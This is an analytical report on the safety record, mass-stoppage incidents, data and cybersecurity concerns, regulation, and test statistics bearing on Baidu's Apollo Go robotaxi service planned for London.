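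Police gave the cause as a "system failure", according to DZRH News' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that because so many cars stopped together, a breakdown in communication with Baidu's central system was more likely than a fault in the driving software. 数智研究社 states the same explanation as fact but cites no official finding. It adds that the lost link triggered the cars' minimal-risk strategy, which made them stop where they were. Apollo Go's messages to passengers also fit a communication breakdown, which is the most likely cause but has not been confirmed.

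If it is right, the cars failed the test Smith described a year earlier. Zhu said they should ideally have pulled over instead of stopping in active lanes.

Passengers also got less help than Chinese planners had in mind. For much of the evening, Lu had none of the three kinds of help described in a draft standard on remote safety officers. Under the draft, a remote officer takes over a car in trouble or pulls it over, a safety officer on the ground deals with the scene, and customer service staff reassure the passengers. The China Academy of Transportation Sciences circulated drafting notes for the standard in January 2025. People from Wuhan's transport bureau and a company that appears to be Baidu's robotaxi business, among others, helped write it.

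Baidu had made no public statement when Wang's article appeared. Apollo Go offered Lu a free ride, another free trip and two 20-yuan vouchers. Wuhan's transport bureau said on 2 April that it would publish its findings, but according to FintecDaily, Apollo Go had not disclosed the cause or its fixes by early September.

### How the authorities responded

Apollo Go's customer service initially told Wang that operations in Wuhan had resumed. FintecDaily reports that customer service confirmed a citywide suspension on 1 April, and later events support this.

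In response to Baidu's outage in Wuhan, China had stopped issuing new licences for self-driving vehicles by the end of April, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Three government agencies had called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told them to carry out reviews. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* explained that companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start pilots or enter more cities during the freeze. It had ended by July, when San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China was authorising robotaxis again.

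Chinese officials also finished drafting a mandatory national standard on 16 June and submitted it for approval. *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026) reports that the draft allows remote assistance but forbids an automated driving system to depend on it for driving. If the connection becomes unstable or the remote staff cannot help, the car must stop safely using its own systems. The rule would address the likely cause of the Wuhan stoppage. Baidu may have to change its software to comply, and London could benefit if Baidu uses the same software there.

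Apollo Go resumed service slowly. By late June it was running normally in Shenzhen, Chengdu, Chongqing and Suzhou, but in Wuhan its app listed the service as open and showed no available cars. The returning cars carried new cards showing passengers where the emergency door release and escape hammer were. In August people in some outer districts of Wuhan could book rides again, though FintecDaily found that customers in one district waited a long time without getting a car. In late November the local authorities were still describing road tests to prepare for a phased return of commercial service, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026).

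One evening's stoppage disrupted Baidu's service in its most important city for eight months. If London's regulators reacted the same way to a stoppage after April 2027, service would not return to normal before the end of the target year.

### San Francisco's power cut

Three months before Baidu's mass stoppage, Waymo had one that was closer to the example of the 50 cars. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut that began at a substation blacked out large parts of San Francisco, including traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, a type of American junction where drivers stop and take turns, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go.

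Waymo cars froze in the middle of rides during a power outage in San Francisco, as Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*. In *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*, Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025) described cars stalled in junctions and blocking main roads, and cited a city official who said the cars had got in the way of emergency vehicles. According to Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but a sudden spike in their confirmation requests created a backlog, and the slow replies added to the congestion.

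Waymo still had a working connection to its fleet, so it could tell the cars to pull over and park, then bring them back to depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reported that the company then updated its software to give cars more information about power cuts. According to LexisNexis (2025), Waymo had set its confirmation rules when it first deployed its cars and had not yet adapted them to a fleet of more than 2,500. Asking for confirmation, a sensible precaution with a few dozen cars, created a new way for the service to fail when there were thousands.

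Two American safety researchers, Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman, want extra permit conditions for robotaxi companies whose fleets pass a certain size, requiring them to show that they could cope if many cars failed at once. LexisNexis reported that Koopman saw the stoppage as a warning, because the same failure during an earthquake would have caused real trouble. A London fleet of a few dozen cars might fall below such a threshold.

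Waymo's advice-based system failed too, so Baidu could not solve the problem just by giving up remote driving. The larger difference is that Waymo published its explanation within three days, and outsiders could judge whether its update addressed the cause, which they cannot do for Baidu.

### Who would move a stopped car in London

Lyft would run daily operations in London and Baidu would provide technical support, so Baidu's staff would presumably help a stopped car remotely and Lyft's would go out to it. It is still unclear who would take charge if 30 cars stopped at once, how many recovery crews there would be, or how quickly they would have to reach a car.

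The location of the control centre also matters. In Dubai, Baidu has opened its first Apollo Go Park outside China. A company executive quoted by the Dubai Media Office called it a foundation for localising operations. If London's remote drivers sat in Wuhan, about 9,000 kilometres away, a signal would take at least 0.09 seconds to travel there and back through optical fibre. A car at 20 mph moves 0.8 metres in that time, and the mobile network and video processing would add to the delay. Passengers would also need help in English. The support agent Smith reached in Wuhan spoke only Chinese and could not translate.

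On London streets where parked vehicles leave too little room for two cars to pass, a single stopped RT6 will block a fire engine. Recovery should be easier if the London cars keep their steering wheels, as the ones in Wuhan did, because a trained person could get in and drive. A firefighter would first have to know how to open the car, make sure it would not set off again and switch it to manual control. It is unclear whether Baidu and Lyft have agreed a procedure for this with London's emergency services.

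The Brent tests provide little evidence about remote help or stopped cars as long as the person in the car deals with each problem. Hong Kong had Baidu add operators in a control centre while backup operators were still in the cars, and a similar step in London would be a sign that the companies were preparing to remove the safety driver. The companies could also safely rehearse a failure like the one in Wuhan by cutting the connection to every test car at once and recording how many leave the traffic lane before they stop.

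## Data, cybersecurity and the use of Chinese technology

Baidu's staff would help a stuck car through a connection that also carries recordings out of the car and new software into it. Because Baidu is Chinese, some politicians would treat that connection as a national security risk. There is no public evidence that Baidu has misused Apollo Go's recordings or taken control of a car for a hostile purpose. The British government still has to decide how far to guard against either possibility, and a late decision could cause the companies to miss their 2027 target.

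### What the car records

The RT6's cameras and lidars record the street, including faces, number plates and the fronts of houses, and the car continuously logs its position. Robotaxis usually also have cameras and microphones in the cabin so staff can respond to emergencies and check for damage or lost property. The booking app stores the passenger's name, phone number, payment details and past trips.

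A developer needs the street recordings to train its software on rare events, correct its maps and reconstruct collisions. Remote staff also need live images.

At ten frames a second, the ten cameras described in *Apollo World* would take 3.6 million images per car in a ten-hour day. At an assumed 200 kilobytes each, the images would total 720 gigabytes, and sending them as they were taken would require a constant 160 megabits a second. A car would struggle to sustain that rate over a mobile network, so it probably uploads selected clips and keeps the rest until staff can copy it at a depot. An inspector who monitored only the mobile connection would miss most of the data.

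Baidu, Lyft and Freenow do not appear to have said publicly where they store recordings from London, how long they keep them or who in China can access them. Since Lyft would run the marketplace, names and payment details could stay with Freenow, and Baidu would need only a trip number, a pick-up point and a destination. But Baidu's engineers, many of whom work in China, need the sensor recordings to improve the software.

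*Smartphones on wheels*, a report by the Warsaw research institute OSW, distinguishes the risk of accidents from the collection of data about a car's surroundings and the people inside it, and each needs its own safeguards.

### Personal data

A recording of a trip from someone's home to a clinic is revealing even without the person's name. A dishonest employee could leak it, a hacker could steal it, or a government could demand it. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, so critics doubt that a Chinese company could refuse such a demand.

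Britain's main data protection law, the UK GDPR, protects passengers and people the cars film in the street. Pedestrians cannot realistically give consent, so the operator needs another legal ground, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the intrusion. Before filming public places on a large scale, it must assess the risks in writing. It must also collect only the data it needs and delete it afterwards.

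Britain has not recognised China's data protection as adequate, so a company that sends personal data there normally has to sign an approved contract and assess whether Chinese law would undermine that contract. The same duty applies when the data is stored in London but another company in China can open it. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530m under the EU's version of the law, largely because staff in China could view European users' data remotely. TikTok appealed.

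An inspector could ask Baidu and Freenow for the risk assessment, the transfer contract and the access logs. They could then pick one journey and check who had opened its recordings and whether the companies had deleted them on the promised date. Software could also blur faces and number plates before the recordings leave the car. But blurring does not hide a person's regular route, and it can remove details that help the driving software, such as which way a pedestrian is looking.

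### Sensitive places

Anyone can photograph a London street, and Google has published images of most of the city's streets. A robotaxi fleet also records streets repeatedly and measures them precisely. If 30 cars each passed a building twice a day, they would record it about 1,800 times a month, including the distance to every gate and barrier.

Chinese regulators have the same worry about their own roads. According to OSW, they warn that data from millions of vehicles could be used to estimate traffic around military units. China restricts data it considers important, and Tesla set up a data centre there in 2021 to keep its Chinese cars' data in the country.

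Chris Miller, a historian at Tufts University, pointed out in testimony to a US congressional commission that autonomous driving requires camera and lidar data about the streets (Miller (2026), in *Taking a Bigger Byte*). A car must keep its sensors on when it passes a barracks, but it does not have to store the recordings. The operator could mark zones where the software discards recordings, or keep the cars out of those zones altogether. The zones would have to be broad, because a precise list of secret sites would give Baidu the information the government wanted to protect.

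To check this, an inspector could ride through a zone in a test car, then search the uploads and the car's storage drives for images of the zone.

### Updates and remote commands

A software update can change how every car in the fleet brakes. Cars normally install only software that carries the developer's digital signature, which proves who issued it and that nobody has altered it since. This stops outsiders from installing their own software, but it doesn't protect against harmful software signed by the developer, whether by choice or under pressure. Encrypting the remote-driving link also doesn't protect against misuse by the developer.

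Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, investigated this kind of access in 2025. It took a bus made by the Chinese company Yutong into a disused mine to isolate it from outside signals. Yutong could reach the bus's battery and power controls remotely for updates and diagnostics, so in theory it could have stopped the bus. Ruter did not report that Yutong had done so. Britain's Department for Transport then looked into Yutong buses in the UK with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency.

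Two United Nations regulations cover vehicle cybersecurity and software updates. Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to manage cyber risks throughout a car's life and to report to the approval authority at least once a year. Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to track the software version in each car, check that updates are authentic and work out beforehand whether an update changes anything the authority has approved. If an update fails, the car must return to the previous version or to a safe state.

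Britain helped to write both UN regulations. The EU has applied them to all new cars since July 2024, and Britain has been moving to add them to its own approval scheme. Under the government's code of practice for trials, which is not itself law, the test cars in Brent should have good cybersecurity. Baidu does not appear to have published evidence that the RT6 meets either regulation.

These rules rely on the manufacturer to manage its own system honestly, so a government that distrusts the manufacturer would want further safeguards. It could require a British organisation to add a second signature to each update before any car in London installs it, and allow only a control centre in Britain to send driving commands. An inspector could then check cars at random by comparing a digital fingerprint of their software with that of the approved version.

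A match would prove that the car was running the software the authorities had tested, but not that the software was harmless, because nobody can read a large neural network line by line and rule out unwanted behaviour.

The inspector would also have to check for functions that are unnecessary in London. China will require new cars with driver assistance to support continuous safety monitoring, data recording and remote management, as Kong (2026) reported in *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban*. The requirement is a safety standard, but exported cars may have the same hardware.

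Cutting the connection to the test cars to rehearse a stoppage like the one in Wuhan would also test their security. Nobody has presented the Wuhan stoppage as an attack, but if a lost connection caused it, an attacker could have had the same effect by disabling Baidu's central system, without taking control of any car.

### British policy

Britain has no general ban on Chinese connected cars. The Ministry of Defence said in 2025 that it had no central restriction on Chinese-made vehicles at its sites, although individual sites could set stricter rules.

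In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *China and the UK economy* (2026), published on 2 November, MPs called for stronger regulation of data traffic between connected vehicles in Britain and foreign entities. They also wanted to ban high-risk connected technology from critical national infrastructure and to divide trade with China into red, amber and green zones, with the red zone closed to Chinese trade and investment. The report's summary does not specify which zone a robotaxi would fall into.

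The committee cannot make laws. The government normally replies to such reports within two months, so it may say in early 2027 whether it accepts the recommendation on vehicle data.

A decision without warning is a greater threat to the timetable. *Government has failed to deliver on China promises, says BIST Committee* (2026) criticised ministers for blocking the Chinese company Ming Yang's planned £1.5bn wind turbine factory at the last moment, after years of negotiations, on unspecified security grounds. Baidu could likewise spend most of 2027 meeting technical requirements and then be refused regardless of the inspection results.

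Chinese experts quoted in *UK parliamentary committee seeks China trade curbs, tariff preparations* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) said that protectionist restrictions could shut British firms out of opportunities in China. That gives ministers a reason to avoid a public ban, but not necessarily to approve Apollo Go.

### The American restrictions

Baidu could not offer its planned London service in the United States because a Commerce Department rule of January 2025 bans automated driving software and vehicle communication systems with Chinese or Russian links. The software ban starts with model year 2027 cars and the hardware ban with model year 2030.

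Congress is trying to put these limits into law and extend them. In May 2026, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, and the Democrat Debbie Dingell introduced the Connected Vehicle Security Act in the House (Vimal (2026), in *US bill seeks to codify curbs on Chinese connected vehicles*). A Senate committee approved a version in July. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, warned that the bill needed substantial changes before it could become law (Li (2026), in *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*). One difficulty was the bill's limits on Chinese ownership, which could affect carmakers based outside China, according to Yu (2026), in *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties*.

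On 3 December, sponsors from both parties and both chambers of the US Congress announced an agreement in principle to ban vehicles and connected technology tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The draft would phase in bans on import, production, sale and resale from January 2027 (Vimal (2026), in *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries*). Congress had not passed it by 5 December.

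The sponsors combine security arguments with economic ones. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), Moolenaar called Chinese-made vehicles "rolling data collection devices" and also wanted to stop them undercutting American manufacturers. Livingston's *Bill to ban certain Chinese cars approved by Senate panel* (2026) reports that Bernie Moreno, the Senate sponsor, was concerned about remote control of locks and ignition and wished that America's allies had acted sooner.

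American politicians have also raised concerns about Baidu by name. A letter published by Debbie Dingell's office (2023) listed Baidu Apollo among seven Chinese companies that were licensed to test in California and had together driven nearly half a million miles there in a year. That November, 14 members of the House wrote to Baidu and nine other companies to ask what data they collected during tests and whether they had financial ties to the Chinese Communist Party (Nextgov's *China-owned autonomous vehicle firms are collecting data during US tests* (2023)). The letters did not allege that Baidu had passed data to the Chinese state.

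On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Baidu to its list of companies that it says aid the Chinese military. Baidu denies any military ties, according to Rallies' *Pentagon Blocks Baidu Contracts from June 2026 Under Expanded Military List* (2026). O'Keeffe (2026) explained in *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, three of China's biggest companies* that the list has few immediate legal effects beyond defence contracts, and that under China's policy of "military-civil fusion" the Pentagon could in theory justify listing almost any Chinese company with a US presence. The listing is therefore weak evidence about Apollo Go, and it does not prohibit Lyft or Uber from working with Baidu in London.

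No US official or legislator appears to have objected publicly to either partnership, but both companies could still face questions. In July Moolenaar wrote to the owner of two Washington sports teams about a partnership with Alibaba, another company on the list, according to the Select Committee on the CCP. In November he and the committee's senior Democrat questioned Mercedes-Benz about its Chinese technology partnerships (AsiaOne, *US lawmakers want Mercedes-Benz to disclose details of Chinese ties*, 2026). Lawyers at Holland & Knight advise companies with any connection to a listed firm to screen their business relationships now (Slaughter and Smith, 2026).

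### Excluding Chinese systems or inspecting them

Supporters of exclusion argue that inspections are not enough, because Baidu will keep updating its software after an inspector approves it, and British authorities cannot easily question or punish staff in China. American carmakers, who have a commercial interest in a ban, also warn that Chinese cars can send information to Beijing (CBS News' *American automakers urge Congress to ban Chinese vehicle sales in the U.S.* (2026)). London would lose relatively little by excluding Apollo Go, because Waymo and Wayve are developing services there too.

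Opponents of excluding Chinese technology see the security argument as a pretext. Techdirt's *Automakers Pressure Congress To Ban Chinese EVs To ‘Protect Privacy’* (2026) called the American legislation protectionist, and a Chinese trade chamber quoted by Global Times said the US rule would slow progress, raise costs and harm consumers. Hackers can also attack cars made in any country. *Could cyber criminals hack your car?* (Jervis, 2026) puts the number of connected cars in Britain at more than 19 million. A ban on a few dozen RT6s would therefore leave most of the country's exposure in place.

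Some of Waymo's newer cars come from a Chinese manufacturer, but Waymo maintains that its own American technology makes them secure. Fix (2026), in *Washington blocked Polestar. So why are Chinese-built robotaxis on American streets?*, asked who was checking this. Baidu cannot make the same argument because it supplies Apollo Go's car, driving software and technical support. Lyft and Freenow could hold the booking data and employ the local staff, but they do not appear to have explained publicly how they would limit Baidu's access.

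For a fleet of a few dozen cars, technical safeguards could probably reduce the first two risks to an acceptable level. Storing data in Britain, limiting access to it and deleting it early would protect passengers, and exclusion zones would keep the cars from recording the most sensitive sites. Outside control is harder to prevent, because Baidu must be able to change the software to fix faults. Requiring a British party to sign each update as well would slow down a harmful one, but it would also delay an urgent safety fix. The potential harm would grow with the fleet. Stopping thirty cars on command would disrupt traffic in Brent for an evening, while stopping several thousand could block much of London.

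## Apollo Go's safety record and what tests in London can prove

Baidu's argument for running Apollo Go in London without drivers relies heavily on how far its cars have already driven. Judging their safety also requires the number of crashes they have had and an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance on the same roads. Baidu has published little about either.

### How far Apollo Go has driven

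The latest distance in the table below is for the end of October 2026 and comes from a report on Baidu's third-quarter results, *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026). The report has no totals for rides or driverless distance, so the latest figures for those are from August.

| Date | Cities | Rides | Distance | Driverless distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 22 | over 17 million | over 240 million km | over 140 million km |
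| April–May 2026 | 27 | over 22 million | over 330 million km | over 220 million km |
| August 2026 | 28 | over 23 million | over 350 million km | over 240 million km |
| October 2026 | 30 | not given | over 390 million km | not given |

The November and August rows come from Baidu's own announcements (Baidu, 2025; Baidu, 2026), except for the August ride total, which comes from Quartr's *Baidu (BIDU) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). The spring figures come from Juurikas's *Baidu Apollo Go robotaxis hit London streets with Freenow by Lyft* (2026). Baidu says in a footnote that its operating data comes from unaudited internal records.

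Between November 2025 and August 2026, Apollo Go's cars drove about 110 million kilometres, about 100 million of them without a safety driver. The recent record is therefore much more relevant to a driverless service than the early one.

Rides grew more slowly. Apollo Go completed 3.2 million driverless rides in the first three months of 2026, Juurikas reported, but its ride total rose by only about a million between April and August. The suspension in Wuhan is the likely reason, and Quartr reported that Baidu expected growth to pick up as operations resumed. Distance is more useful than ride count for judging safety, because a car can hit someone when it has no passenger.

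Baidu gradually widened its test area in London during the third quarter, according to 杨. It does not appear to have published how far its cars have driven there, how often safety drivers have taken over or whether the cars have had any collisions.

### What Baidu claims

On 17 November 2026 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told the APEC CEO Summit in Shenzhen that robotaxis were about ten times as safe as human drivers. Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026) applied the number to Apollo Go in its headline. 凤凰网's *李彦宏APEC谈自动驾驶* (2026) reported it as a remark about driverless taxis in general, which would include Waymo's. Neither article specifies which human drivers Li was comparing them with or how he measured safety. The ratio could differ greatly depending on whether he counted deaths, injuries, insurance claims or all crashes.

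In 2024 Baidu reported that its robotaxis had generated insurance claims at one-fourteenth the rate of human drivers over the previous two years. A claim can follow anything from a scraped bumper to a serious injury. A company with its own workshops may also repair small dents without claiming, which would lower its rate without making its cars any safer.

In November 2025 Baidu said its robotaxis averaged one airbag deployment about every 10 million kilometres, or 6.3 million miles. This is a better measure, since an airbag goes off only in a fairly violent impact and a company can't easily overlook it. But hitting a pedestrian or cyclist often doesn't set off a car's airbags, so the measure leaves out many of the collisions that matter most in London.

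Airbag crash rates are an unreliable way to compare Apollo Go with Waymo. Waymo's cars have had an airbag crash roughly every 3 million miles, which makes Apollo Go look twice as safe, but Waymo counts a crash if an airbag goes off in any vehicle involved, and Baidu may count only its own. The two fleets also drive at different speeds on different roads.

Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re showed in 2024 how a company can make such a comparison checkable. Over 25.3 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars led to nine insurance claims for damaged property and two for injuries. Swiss Re used its own data on human drivers to calculate that they would have led to about 78 and 26 over the same distance. Baidu does not appear to have published the number of claims, the distance or the group of human drivers behind its figure of one-fourteenth.

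### The collisions that became public

In July 2024 an Apollo Go car touched a pedestrian at a junction in Wuhan. Baidu said the car had started moving on a green light while the pedestrian was crossing on red, and that a hospital check found no obvious injuries. This explanation would be a weaker defence in London, where pedestrians can legally cross on red.

In August 2025, an Apollo Go car carrying a woman fell into a construction pit in Chongqing. Local people helped her climb out, and she was reportedly unhurt. Baidu does not appear to have publicly explained why the car failed to detect the pit, or whether an out-of-date map played a part.

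A count of only the collisions in which the robotaxi was to blame could leave out crashes like those during the Wuhan stoppage, when drivers ran into stationary Apollo Go cars. Those drivers may have been legally at fault, but a robotaxi that stops in a fast lane and is hit has helped to cause the crash.

These incidents became public through videos, passengers and news reports. They can't be used to calculate a collision rate, because most minor collisions never reach the news. American regulators publish the reports that companies must file on crashes involving automated driving systems, so outsiders can count Waymo's collisions. China has no comparable public list.

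### What outsiders would need to check the record

The first requirement is a full set of crash reports, including collisions that other people caused. Each report should give the time and place, the speeds, any injuries and whether a safety driver was aboard.

Outsiders would also need to compare the robotaxis with human drivers on similar roads. Police in Britain record about 100,000 injury collisions a year, or roughly 0.3 per million vehicle miles. In London the rate is about one per million miles, because the city has more junctions, pedestrians and cyclists. A robotaxi fleet that matched London's average would therefore look about three times as dangerous as human drivers if Baidu compared it with the national rate. Comparing a fleet's record on quiet roads with human driving in a busy city would make the fleet look safer than it is.

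Differences between roads can also skew safety comparisons within a city. Suppose human drivers have 0.5 injury collisions per million miles on wide, quiet roads and 1.5 on crowded ones, and drive half their miles on each. Their average is 1.0. A robotaxi that is just as safe as they are on each type of road, but drives 90% of its miles on the quiet ones, will average 0.6 and seem 40% safer. Baidu would have to publish its distance by road type, speed limit and time of day before anyone could correct for this.

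### How Waymo compares itself with human drivers

Waymo's researchers made many of these corrections in a 2025 study in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The study covered 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a safety driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin by the end of January 2025. The researchers compared Waymo's crashes with police-reported crashes of ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas. They left out motorways, gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, and adjusted for unreported injury crashes.

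The comparison included every crash regardless of who caused it and grouped the crashes into 11 types. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death than the human benchmark. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less common, and those that injured cyclists were 82% less common. The largest reduction, 96%, was in injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. Waymo later extended the comparison to 127 million miles, up to September 2025, and reported about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes of all kinds.

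Waymo's own staff wrote the study, but the crash reports behind it are public, so others can check much of the work. The human benchmark is less certain because nobody knows exactly how many minor injuries go unreported. It also includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic emergency braking. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat, and the British legal standard refers to a careful and competent driver.

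Deaths are too rare for Waymo's study to show whether its cars reduce them. At the American average of about 12 deaths per billion miles, 56.7 million miles of human driving would lead to fewer than one death.

### Why neither record transfers directly to London

Waymo's percentages compare its cars with drivers in America, where the road death rate is much higher than in Britain. In 2024 Britain had 1,602 road deaths, or about 4.8 for every billion vehicle miles. A car that had 60% fewer fatal crashes than the American average would only match the British average.

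Phoenix's streets are also wide, dry and laid out on a grid, with few roundabouts. London's lower speeds should make collisions less severe, but its narrow streets, parked vans and crowds of pedestrians give a car more chances to make a mistake. Waymo's study is good evidence that an automated car can be safer than human drivers in places its developer knows well, but it can't show that Baidu's cars are safer than human drivers.

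Apollo Go's own record is more relevant because it concerns Baidu's technology, but almost all of it comes from places that drive on the right. It also combines several generations of cars and many versions of the software, so a kilometre that an older model drove in 2022 is weak evidence about the safety of an RT6 in 2027. Baidu could help by publishing collision data separately for the RT6 and for each major software release.

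### How many miles would be enough

Suppose collisions happen at random, at an average rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn), where e is about 2.718. If r were high, a long drive without a collision would be very unlikely. Statisticians usually rule out rates that would give such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Solving e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = 3, so:

upper limit on the rate = 3 ÷ miles without a collision

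A fleet of 50 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would cover about 1.8 million miles a year. The table shows how far the fleet would have to drive without an event to demonstrate that its event rate is below various benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Events per billion miles | Miles without an event | Time for 50 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, round number | 5 | 600 million | about 330 years |
| Deaths, Britain in 2024 | 4.8 | 625 million | about 340 years |
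| Injury collisions, Britain | about 300 | 10 million | about 5½ years |
| Injury collisions, London | about 1,000 | 3 million | about 20 months |

The British death rate changes little from year to year, so figures for another recent year would give almost the same answer.

The last row slightly overstates the miles needed. Most injury collisions involve more than one vehicle, so the average vehicle's risk of being in a collision is higher than the number of collisions per vehicle mile. With about 1.8 vehicles per collision, London's rate becomes 1.8 vehicles involved per million vehicle miles. The 50 cars would then need to drive about 1.7 million miles, which would take about 11 months.

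Even Apollo Go's worldwide total of 390 million kilometres (about 242 million miles) is too small to show whether its cars have a lower death rate than British traffic. If none of them had ever been in a fatal collision, the upper limit on Apollo Go's death rate would still be about 12 per billion miles, more than twice the British rate. For the 240 million driverless kilometres alone, the limit would be about 20 per billion miles.

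The Hong Kong record is even smaller, at about 149,000 miles by the end of May 2026. Over that distance, an average human driver in London would expect 0.27 injury collisions and have about a three in four chance of having none.

The London tests will probably be too short as well. ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026) reported Baidu's estimate that a car with a safety driver takes about three years to cover 100,000 kilometres. That is 57 miles a day. If 30 cars kept up that pace from the first day in Brent until the end of 2027, they would cover about 890,000 miles, roughly half the distance they would need.

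A clean record over that distance would still be some evidence of safety, since average London drivers would have only about a 20% chance of achieving it. But it would support a claim about driverless cars only if the cars had no safety drivers, and Baidu has not yet driven any miles in London without them.

The test is also hard to pass, even for a safe car. A car exactly as safe as the average driver would have only a 5% chance of completing the required distance without an injury collision. The chance is 22% for a car twice as safe and 74% for one ten times as safe, as Li described. A single collision raises the required distance from 1.7 million miles to about 2.6 million, but doesn't prove that the car is worse than human drivers.

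Software updates make the problem worse. If Baidu updated the software every month, 50 cars would drive only about 150,000 miles on each version. Someone would have to judge whether the miles from older versions still counted as evidence of the newest version's safety.

### What supervised tests can show

Small mistakes are much more common than injuries, so tests with a small fleet can measure how often they happen. Suppose the cars in Brent misjudge a certain kind of mini-roundabout once every 1,000 miles. Thirty cars that each drive 57 miles a day will make the mistake about 50 times a month, enough for engineers to find a pattern. By the same formula, if the cars drive 3,000 miles after a software change without repeating the mistake, Baidu can be fairly confident that it has become less common. The fleet covers that distance in two days.

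This works only if the cars encounter the same situation repeatedly. A fleet could drive 3,000 miles along main roads without reaching a mini-roundabout. Baidu should therefore count mistakes per roundabout entered, or per parked van passed, as well as per mile.

Near misses are useful too. Engineers can record how hard the car brakes, how many seconds it was from hitting something, and the time between a pedestrian leaving a spot and the car reaching it. If that last gap is often below a second, the car is leaving too little room, even if it never touches anyone. Hard braking can be the right response, such as when a car stops for a child, so someone has to review each case.

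The best-known measure is how often safety drivers take over. California publishes takeover figures from companies' supervised tests, and Baidu's results there show the risk of reading too much into them. In 2018 the company reported a takeover about every 206 miles. In 2019 it reported six in 108,300 miles, or one every 18,050, which put it ahead of Waymo. Its cars may well have improved, but a nearly ninetyfold improvement in a year is hard to believe. Companies chose their own test routes and had some discretion over which takeovers they had to report.

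Takeovers also happen for different reasons. During the Lantau demonstration, the operator took over only to comply with the licence. Other drivers might take over because a cyclist wobbles nearby, even though the software would have coped, or to prevent a serious crash. A total that combines these cases has no clear meaning. A company that wants a low number can also tell its drivers to wait longer before they intervene, which makes the tests more dangerous.

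### The collisions that safety drivers prevent

Conversely, a good safety driver steps in before the software's worst mistakes cause crashes, so the Brent cars could drive for months without hitting anyone and still be unready to drive without one.

Engineers deal with this by replaying each takeover in simulation without the driver's intervention. In 2020, Waymo published results from this method for about 6.1 million miles in Arizona, almost all with safety drivers. Its cars had 18 actual collisions or other contacts. The simulations added 29 that would probably have happened if nobody had taken over, which was more than half of the combined total.

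Such replays require assumptions about what everyone else would have done, such as whether a pedestrian would have jumped back or the other driver would have braked. Baidu could make its results more credible by letting an independent group choose a sample of takeovers and repeat the simulations with different assumptions.

Safety drivers can also fail to intervene. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its safety driver had been watching a video on a phone. Watching a car that almost never makes mistakes is dull, so people become less alert as the software improves. A collision in Brent could result from a fault in the software, a slow response by the safety driver or both. Investigators would need recordings from inside the car to tell which.

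The takeover count would be useful only if Baidu and Freenow wrote down the categories before the tests, applied them to every takeover, and reported the distance driven, the roads and the software version. A steady fall in takeovers that prevented a collision, on the same streets and with the same instructions to drivers, would be good evidence of progress.

### Simulation, test tracks and the safety case

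ChinaTechNews.com reported that Apollo World can generate up to 100,000 kilometres of simulated driving a day. At that rate, it would need more than 27 years to cover the 625 million miles in the table. Simulation is more useful for practising rare situations than for adding distance. Engineers can take one encounter from Brent, such as a child running out from behind a van, and simulate it thousands of times with different lighting, speeds for the child and gaps between the vehicles.

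Road tests can also show whether the simulator is accurate. Baidu can drive a route in Brent, recreate it in Apollo World and check whether the simulated car brakes in the same places. If the simulated car stops smoothly at a junction where the real one keeps hesitating, Baidu can't rely much on the simulator's results for that junction.

Engineers can also use a test track to put the real car in situations too dangerous to arrange on a street. For example, they can pull a child-sized dummy out from behind a parked van at an exact speed and measure where the car stops. They can repeat this at night, in heavy rain or with a sensor switched off. Calculations of the RT6's stopping distance could then use measured reaction times instead of assumed ones.

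The earlier formula also works with test runs in place of miles. If the car stops in time in all 60 runs, its failure rate in that exact test is probably below 5%. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 would take 3,000 successful runs. Those are easier to do in simulation, once track tests have confirmed that the simulated brakes and sensors behave like the real ones.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, based here on evidence from road tests, track tests and simulation. One claim might be that the RT6 can safely pass parked vans on a 20 mph street. Road tests show how often people step out from behind vans in Brent and how fast the car usually passes the vans. Track tests check the car's sensors and brakes, and simulation covers combinations of conditions that neither has produced. The safety case must also state what remains uncertain and what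 Baidu will do about it, such as lowering the car's speed or avoiding certain streets at school closing time.

An independent reviewer can then look for weak points. For instance, if the car has encountered only a few dozen people stepping into the road, the estimate of how often people do this may be badly wrong. Baidu and Freenow do not appear to have published a safety case for London, even in summary. Parts of one might have to stay confidential, but the companies could publish the main claims, the test results behind them and the reviewer's objections.

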